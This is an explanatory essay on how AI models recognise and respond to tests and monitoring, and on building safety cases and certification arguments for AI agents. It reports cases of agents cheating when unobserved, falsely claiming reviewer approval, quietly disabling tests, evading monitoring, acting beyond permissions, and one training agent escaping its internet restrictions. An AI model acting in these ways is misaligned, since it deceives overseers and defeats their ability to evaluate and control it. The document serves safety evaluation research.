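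Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested can underestimate how often it recognises a test, because it may adjust its behaviour to a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, but those models may still have recognised the tests. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can overestimate recognition, because the question itself suggests a test, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out.

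Researchers can also look in a network's activations for signs that it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it studied distinguished tests from ordinary use in some layers. But a model may make this distinction, internally or in words, without it affecting what the model does. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the cues that indicate a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

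### When recognition changes behaviour

Covert rule-breaking became more common when Apollo and OpenAI removed remarks about being tested from models' written reasoning, and less common when they inserted such remarks. This complicates their study's main result, that special training cut covert behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from about 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* notes that part of the improvement may have come from the model adapting its behaviour to tests.

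The effect varies between models. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models in 2026 and found little change in behaviour. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks were different, but they mean that a tester cannot assume a model's remark about testing has influenced the answer that follows.

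The most direct comparison of testing with use comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models respond to warnings or restrictions during long tasks. They matched cases from a safety test with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of the Volkswagen case, in which the test made the cars look better than they were.

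The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they mentioned it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in files. A warning in a file can look like such an instruction, and a model that ignores it would pass the test it thought it was taking.

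Those figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an intervention. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones and there were only six models, but the intervention is good evidence that the supposed purpose of a test affects behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request if it treated the exchange in its reasoning as a test of ability rather than safety.

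One newer model did behave differently when simply told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate, that of Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

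### Suppressing the signal inside the network

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so, and editing the prompt or its written reasoning does not remove that recognition. Researchers therefore also edit the model's activations. They find a direction in which the activations differ between tests and ordinary use, then subtract it during a test. If the model then behaves worse, recognising the test was probably improving its behaviour.

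Hua and colleagues tried the method on a model whose behavior outside tests they already knew, because they had trained it to add type hints (labels stating what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), adjusting the activations made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. The method can therefore work, at least for a simple habit deliberately trained into a model.

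*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes Anthropic's use of suppression on a released model, which Anthropic has repeated since. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic reports that suppression raised deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

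These results have at least two explanations. The first is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. The second is that requests for help with a crime often look staged, so noticing that something is odd may be part of how the model recognises misuse anywhere. In that case, suppressing this awareness would remove a safeguard that also works in ordinary use, and the test would overstate the danger. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes both explanations from Anthropic and says it should not be hard to test which is right. Subtracting a direction can also damage a network in general, so experimenters need to compare the result with that of subtracting an unrelated direction.

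Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested can also work only partly. In Anthropic's tests, suppression made the model mention testing less but had little effect on its unspoken recognition. A small change in behaviour might therefore mean that recognition has little effect on behaviour, or that most of the recognition remained.

### Fragility and strategy

Behaviour can depend on signs of a test in two ways, which Santos-Grueiro calls fragility and strategic dependence. A fragile agent relies on a feature that tests happen to share and fails without it, while a strategic agent uses the feature to switch objectives. In his example, agents cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts but are missing half the time in use. A fragile agent needs the guardrails to find its way. A strategic agent takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails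 and a risky shortcut otherwise.

Over 100,000 simulated test episodes, the strategic agent failed 0.008% of the time and a robust agent 0.009%. In use, the strategic agent failed 48.381% of the time and the robust agent 0.024%. The test results reveal neither fragility nor strategic behavior. The distinction matters because a fragile agent can fail in any way, while a strategic agent competently pursues another objective, which is an unintended goal.

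A tester can check whether a model's behaviour is strategic by changing the apparent purpose of a test while keeping the task the same. Behaviour that is merely fragile need not follow the stated purpose, but the models' behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's intervention did. The models' poor scores are therefore not entirely reassuring. A model that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader wants may fail a test because it has misjudged this, and passing the test could itself be a proxy goal.

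Fable 5.2 may have adapted to one recognisable kind of test. It cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of environments that make cheating tempting, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice had the impression that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If training discouraged cheating mainly in environments that look like traps, it could have produced this pattern without any plan on the model's part.

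### More realistic tests

If an agent cannot distinguish a test from use, it has to treat the two alike, so its behaviour in the test matches its behaviour in use for the situations the test reproduces. Under Santos-Grueiro's inequality, the less information an agent has about which setting it is in, the less its behaviour can differ between them.

OpenAI tries to make its tests realistic by taking real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model continue them. When the model uses a tool, a second language model simulates the tool's reply from a snapshot of the original files. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that inconsistencies in the simulated replies can reveal that the setting is artificial, and that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem so to the next. Surface detail may also be the wrong thing to improve,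 since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether open-weight models recognized a test depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

Developers can also limit how much a model learns about tests during training, as *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* suggests. This is difficult when researchers publish their tests and developers train later models on text from the internet.

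A test may not represent real use even if no model recognises it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a hypothetical test in which a model designs a company's security systems. The model might believe the work is real and still behave differently in another cybersecurity job. The assumption that a model behaves the same way in testing and in use applies only when the inputs are the same, so the tester still has to choose inputs that represent real use.

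### Observation in use

Portable instruments worked on the Volkswagens because they measured the cars in use, so nobody had to assume that the cars behaved the same way in tests. Developers can similarly examine records of what agents do for real users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%, and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their changes. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

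These figures need no correction for artificial settings, although they depend on the method used to find the cases. Their main drawback is that the failures have already happened, so observation cannot support a decision to release an agent for the first time, except through limited trials. It is also a poor way to learn about rare disasters. At 95% confidence, a behaviour that never appeared in 8,600 independent sessions could still occur in as many as one in about 2,900. OpenAI adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, observers cannot see what the agent would have done next.

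An agent could respond to signs of monitoring instead of signs of testing. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models, most of them older, were given a rule to follow in everyday dilemmas. They followed it more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told that they would not be, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. If a developer monitors all use, this difference doesn't bias the measurements, because there is no unmonitored use in which the agent could behave differently. The measurements would no longer be a reliable guide if the monitoring stopped, or if the agent found a place that wasn't monitored.

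### Internal measurements

Reading a model's activations can show how far the model is from treating tests and use alike, though it does not make the model do so. Santos-Grueiro proposes adding activations to the record of each test, since two agents that act identically may compute their actions differently. This would give testers evidence that behaviour alone cannot provide, but they would have to interpret it. Finding a distinction between tests and use in a model's activations proves little if every model has one.

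Anthropic now tries to count only cases where recognizing a test affects a model's choice. An investigator with tools for reading the network examines each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations connect recognition of the test to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

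cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair objection, because a reader who knows only that 43% of the transcripts were affected cannot tell which way to adjust the results. Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests than in use, while suppression made some of Anthropic's models do worse in tests than before.

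Developers could estimate how often a system fails in real use, even for failures they can't observe directly. For a common failure, such as overstating success, they can measure the rate in an ordinary test, in the same test with the system's recognition of being tested suppressed, and in real use. If the test with suppression repeatedly predicts real use better than the ordinary one does, they have some reason to rely on it for failures too rare or too dangerous to observe. They would still be assuming that recognition affects rare failures in the same way as common ones.

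## From test results to a certification claim

Regulators approve aircraft software knowing that nobody can test it completely. They accept an argument that combines passed tests with reviews and with records linking each requirement to the code that implements it. AI developers have begun to combine tests of agents with other evidence in a similar way.

### Tests in aircraft software

Most new aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by how much harm a failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, only a few of which concern structural coverage. The others cover areas such as requirements reviews, change control, and whether someone other than the programmer did the checking.

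Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into detailed ones, and write code from those. They also derive tests from the requirements, record which code and tests belong to each requirement, and measure how much of the code the tests run. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage (roughly, branch coverage), and level A adds MC/DC.

The leap-year program with a mistaken special case for 2032 passes one test for each of the four parts of the calendar rule, but a coverage report would show that the tests never ran the line for 2032. The engineers then have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or left in code that nobody needs. Here they find no requirement that mentions 2032, so they remove the line.

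The records would also show that the courier's rule against parcels over 50 kg is a requirement with no code, which structural coverage could never reveal. But neither check finds a requirement that is itself wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software that pushed the nose down largely did what its designers had specified.

DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so regulators rely on the rigour of the process instead. The argument for this is that people who could read both the requirements and the code have checked each against the other, and that software built this way has a good record. No one has proved that software meeting all 71 objectives will rarely fail.

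### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) points out that in ordinary software, a person turns requirements into decision logic. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the logic from data, often without human involvement. Engineers can still write requirements for the network and test it against them, but they cannot trace a requirement to the parameters that implement it.

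For a neural network, the coverage check also no longer exposes surplus behaviour, because a single input usually runs all of the network's code. If the network had learned a stray rule about 2032, there would be no unexecuted line to reveal it. An unintended goal is surplus behaviour of this kind, since no requirement specifies it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaces the link between requirements and code with what it calls learning assurance. Under the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), developers define the operating conditions a component must handle and show that their data represent those conditions. They also record how they trained the model, measure its performance on data kept out of training, and check that the installed version behaves like the trained one. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into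 formal regulatory material.

The 2024 guidance leaves reinforcement learning for later. Delseny and colleagues also deferred it, considering only supervised learning that finishes before a system enters service as a reasonable first step towards certification. Neither therefore covers the agents discussed here.

Delseny and colleagues also distinguish three errors that training can introduce. The network may be unable to represent the desired function, the training data may favour a different one, or the algorithm may fail to find the best function for the data. The CoinRun agent's network could probably represent a coin-seeking policy, because adding a few levels with moved coins to training greatly improved the result. The algorithm also found a policy that scored well. The error was in the data, which learning assurance examines. But if the developers had defined the operating conditions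 as "levels from this generator", the data would have represented those conditions perfectly.

One practical response is to attach requirements to ordinary components around the model. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records the links from requirements to test results. In its example, a medical service must not return a diagnosis when image quality is too poor. The paper refines this into a requirement that an input gate reject images above a certain level of blur, and then into a test that the gate rejects every image in a blurred set.

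That test provides a lot of evidence about the gate, but a sharp image could still be too dark to diagnose. Passing the test supports the original requirement only if no problem other than blur matters. Arief and colleagues evaluated the tool on its own code, with 36 requirements and 449 tests, so they have shown that its record-keeping works for ordinary software. The tool never counts inconclusive evidence as a pass, and that rule is worth copying for agents.

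### A safety case for one agent

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments for AI systems into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers support its use.

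Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs for one company. It can read the company's code and run programs. A filter controls its network access, and an employee approves each change. The developer wants to claim that the agent has no unintended goal that matters in this use, meaning that for six months no unintended goal will cause a file to leave the company's network, a protected setting to change, or a false report to mislead the employee.

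| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| These three outcomes are the ones that matter | Analysis of hazards and past incidents | Nothing serious is missing from the list |
| Training did not favour a goal that leads to them | Review of rewards, graders and training situations | Reviewers would recognise what training favoured |
| The agent does not pursue them when it has the chance | Tests with opportunities and temptations | The tests include the situations that matter, and the oracle recognises failures |
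| The agent acts the same way in use | Matched comparisons of tests and use | Rare behaviour responds to signs of testing as common behaviour does |
| Safeguards would stop an attempt | Planted attempts and drills | The agent's own attempts would be no harder to catch |
| The system in use is the one the developer evaluated | Records of versions, tools and permissions | Nothing outside the records affects the result |

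Tests can directly support the subclaims about the safeguards and about the agent's behaviour when it has a chance. They can partly support the subclaim about behaviour in use, if the developer compares the test results with records of real work. They cannot show that the list of outcomes is complete or that nobody has changed the agent's permissions since testing.

Apollo Research is examining similar claims at OpenAI, under an agreement signed in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

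Auditors need to check what always accompanied the reward during training, as well as what the reward incentivised. CoinRun's reward never favoured the wall over the coin, but the agent still learned to run to the wall.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection. Suppose that a share θ of runs include an attempt at subversion, and monitors catch a share d of those attempts. Each run then raises a genuine alarm with probability dθ. If N independent runs raise no alarm, the 95% bound on θ is about

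3 / (dN).

With 3 million runs and perfect detection, the bound is one in a million. If monitors catch only 1% of attempts, the bound rises to one in 10,000. Monitors' scores on planted attempts may not match d, their true detection rate.

Weak subclaims can also account for most of the doubt about the final claim. Suppose the coding agent's developer sees a 10% chance that the agent will pursue one of the listed outcomes, and an independent 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The chance of both is 1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a serious outcome is missing from the list, so that neither the tests nor the monitors look for it. Treating that case as a failure brings the total chance of failure to about 6%. Further testing that reduced the doubt about the agent from 10% to 1% would lower the total only to 5.1%, so the developer would do better to look for missing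 outcomes.

### Formal verification of networks

A proof can cover inputs that nobody tested, so it could remove some of these assumptions. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and took five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. They proved, for example, that the network would not indicate that the way was clear if the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

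The corridor agent shows how a simple proof of this kind works. It goes right if 0.9h<sub>1</sub> + 0.1h<sub>2</sub> > 0.5 and left otherwise, where the coin signal h<sub>1</sub> and the wall signal h<sub>2</sub> can each take any value from 0 to 1. If h<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.2, the sum is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, which is below 0.5. This one calculation proves that the agent goes left for all of the infinitely many inputs where h<sub>1</sub> is at most 0.2.

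This method, interval bound propagation, can also fail to prove things that are true. For example, h − h is always 0, but if h lies between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms separately shows only that the result lies between −1 and 1. This imprecision builds up through the layers of a network. More exact methods track how the terms are related, but they can take exponentially longer.

Verifiers can now handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually check that small changes to a given image's pixels do not change its label. That is useful evidence about robustness, but a CoinRun agent could act the same way on every slightly altered image of a level and still be running to the wall instead of the coin.

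The corridor proof was easy because h<sub>1</sub> already meant "the coin is on the right". An agent that sees pixels has no such input, and nobody has an exact formula for all the images that show a coin on the right. A proof about a whole episode would also need a model of how the agent's actions change what it sees next. For the coding agent, the filter is a better candidate for proof because its requirement concerns network connections that a program can list.

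### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network computes its answers, and a good explanation can shorten a proof of the network's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that they trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million lists, few enough for a computer to run the network on all of them and get its exact accuracy.

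The networks mostly solved the task by giving the largest number the most weight and copying it to the output. A proof can use this explanation to check how the network treats numbers two or three at a time, and there are only 262,144 ordered combinations of three. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, which is lower than the true accuracy because the proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

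Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the many small leftover effects with no pattern. A proof had to cover the case where they all pushed in the wrong direction at once, and their total could be large enough to make the guarantee useless. Some of the same researchers later applied the approach to small networks that had learned modular addition and related operations.

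These are proofs about trained networks, so they are the closest existing counterpart to Dijkstra's argument from a program's structure. But "pick the largest number" is an exact specification, and the networks are tiny. An explanation that accounts for 99% of an agent's behaviour would be impressive interpretability research, yet an unintended goal could be in the other 1%. For now, interpretability mainly helps a safety case by suggesting where to look, and a developer should not present it as proof.

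### Knowledge of the training process

Developers know much more about how they trained an agent than about what it learned. They can examine the rewards, search the training situations for things that never varied, and compare saved versions of the model to find when a behaviour appeared. They can also run controlled experiments. For example, if a model starts to misreport its work, they can repeat part of the training without the group of tasks they suspect caused it and see whether the misreporting disappears.

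Such an experiment supports a causal claim that a test of the finished model cannot. In CoinRun, retraining with some of the coins moved showed that their fixed position had contributed to the problem. But the result may not transfer to a larger model, and repeating a large training run is expensive. A negative result is hard to interpret because several groups of tasks might each be enough to produce the same behaviour.

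Training records are most useful in combination with tests. For example, a reviewer who notices that no training task ever denied the agent permission has a good reason to write tests that deny it.

### Two verdicts in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, with a system card that rated the risk from misalignment "low". Six days later, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

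OpenAI based its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on failures in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

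The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. The pattern would fit a proxy goal of finishing tasks even without the user's permission for the necessary steps, but it would also fit a set of bad habits. OpenAI could shelve the model without settling which it was, because it needed to know only that the failures were real and too frequent to accept. The number of situations the tests had missed did not affect that decision.

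A verdict of "low" needs much more support, because it also covers situations that nobody tested. In its pre-release audits, Anthropic simulates conversations, has people read the most suspicious transcripts, and uses tools to examine activations. Treutlein and colleagues' trial showed that such an audit can catch overt sabotage, but the trial did not cover concealed goals. Recognising a test also seems to have influenced Opus 5.5 in about a third of the transcripts that cheema describes. The evidence against open sabotage is therefore fairly good, but the evidence against a goal that the model conceals in tests is weaker.

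"Low" is also a rating of risk. Risk can be low because a model is unlikely to have a harmful goal, because it could do little with one, or because safeguards would stop it. A low rating does not mean that Opus 5.5 has no unintended goals, and its cheating on the benchmark that peralice used may reflect one. The two verdicts are therefore not on the same scale, and they do not by themselves show that Opus 5.5 is better aligned than GPT-6.1 Astra.

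According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the failures and train further models from the same base, rewarding the correct behaviour. That training may target the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so the later models will need new tests that check whether they respect limits in other kinds of work.

### One model in different systems

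GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had also misbehaved in tests. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute before the release, it completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued after reasoning that an action was out of scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to the test conditions, which differ from those in which customers use the model.

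Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make this a general argument. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (such as its prompt, memory and tools), and C is the context, including its users and how people oversee it. Testing M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

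Their example is a medical assistant that answers questions about drug interactions. One hospital passes questions straight to the model. Another adds software that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two assistants behave differently although their weights are identical, so we can't tell from the weights alone which assistant a patient is using.

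An experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that developers cannot always test a model and its scaffolding separately and add up the effects. They collected 180 transcripts from three leading models, each with four kinds of scaffolding. A prompt asking the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but left another's unchanged. A developer who had measured the prompt's effect on one of these models would have predicted the wrong result for the other.

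The experiment covered three models and four scaffolds, with an average of only 15 transcripts per combination. It also measured a helpful habit, so it does not show how scaffolding affects unintended goals. But the logical point does not depend on the experiment. The CoinRun agent, for example, began to miss the coin when experimenters moved it, even though its weights had not changed.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none measured whether a model helps users verify its output. They want developers to state whether their evidence concerns the model, its responses, its interactions or the deployed system. In a safety case, this would mean repeating at least some tests whenever the coding agent received a new tool, even without retraining.

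A model-level test can still rule out a use. If a model readily sends out private files in many different settings, a developer has good reason not to connect it to a company's network. But such tests cannot justify approving a combination of tools and permissions that nobody has evaluated.

### Safety cases for training runs

An agent can cause harm before anyone deploys it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. (This was not GPT-6.1 Astra.)

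Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

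The proposed documentation covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and have strong models try to escape the training environment. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

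A separate team member would write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. Each senior reviewer could veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This borrows the independence that DO-178C requires for its most critical software, although the reviewers would still work for the company that wants to train the model.

thezvi thought the proposals would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry was the reliance on listing risks, which is the weakness of the coding agent's list of three outcomes. Another was that the guidelines do not clearly count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard stops it. That omission matters for testing, because a blocked attempt is still evidence about the agent's goal.

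OpenAI has since put part of the proposal into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case. A new system called Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It would have shortened only the part of September's delay that came after a person or a monitoring program had decided to intervene.

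OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI has to rely less on containment and more on alignment. The safety case therefore depends most on the agent's goals at release, when tests have to represent the widest range of situations.

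Outside assessors may make some of this evidence easier to check. OpenAI has given Apollo, METR and two other organisations access to selected internal models and data. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. thezvi objects that this access falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

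Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate before a model crosses each set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, companies would have to show that they can still monitor their models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.
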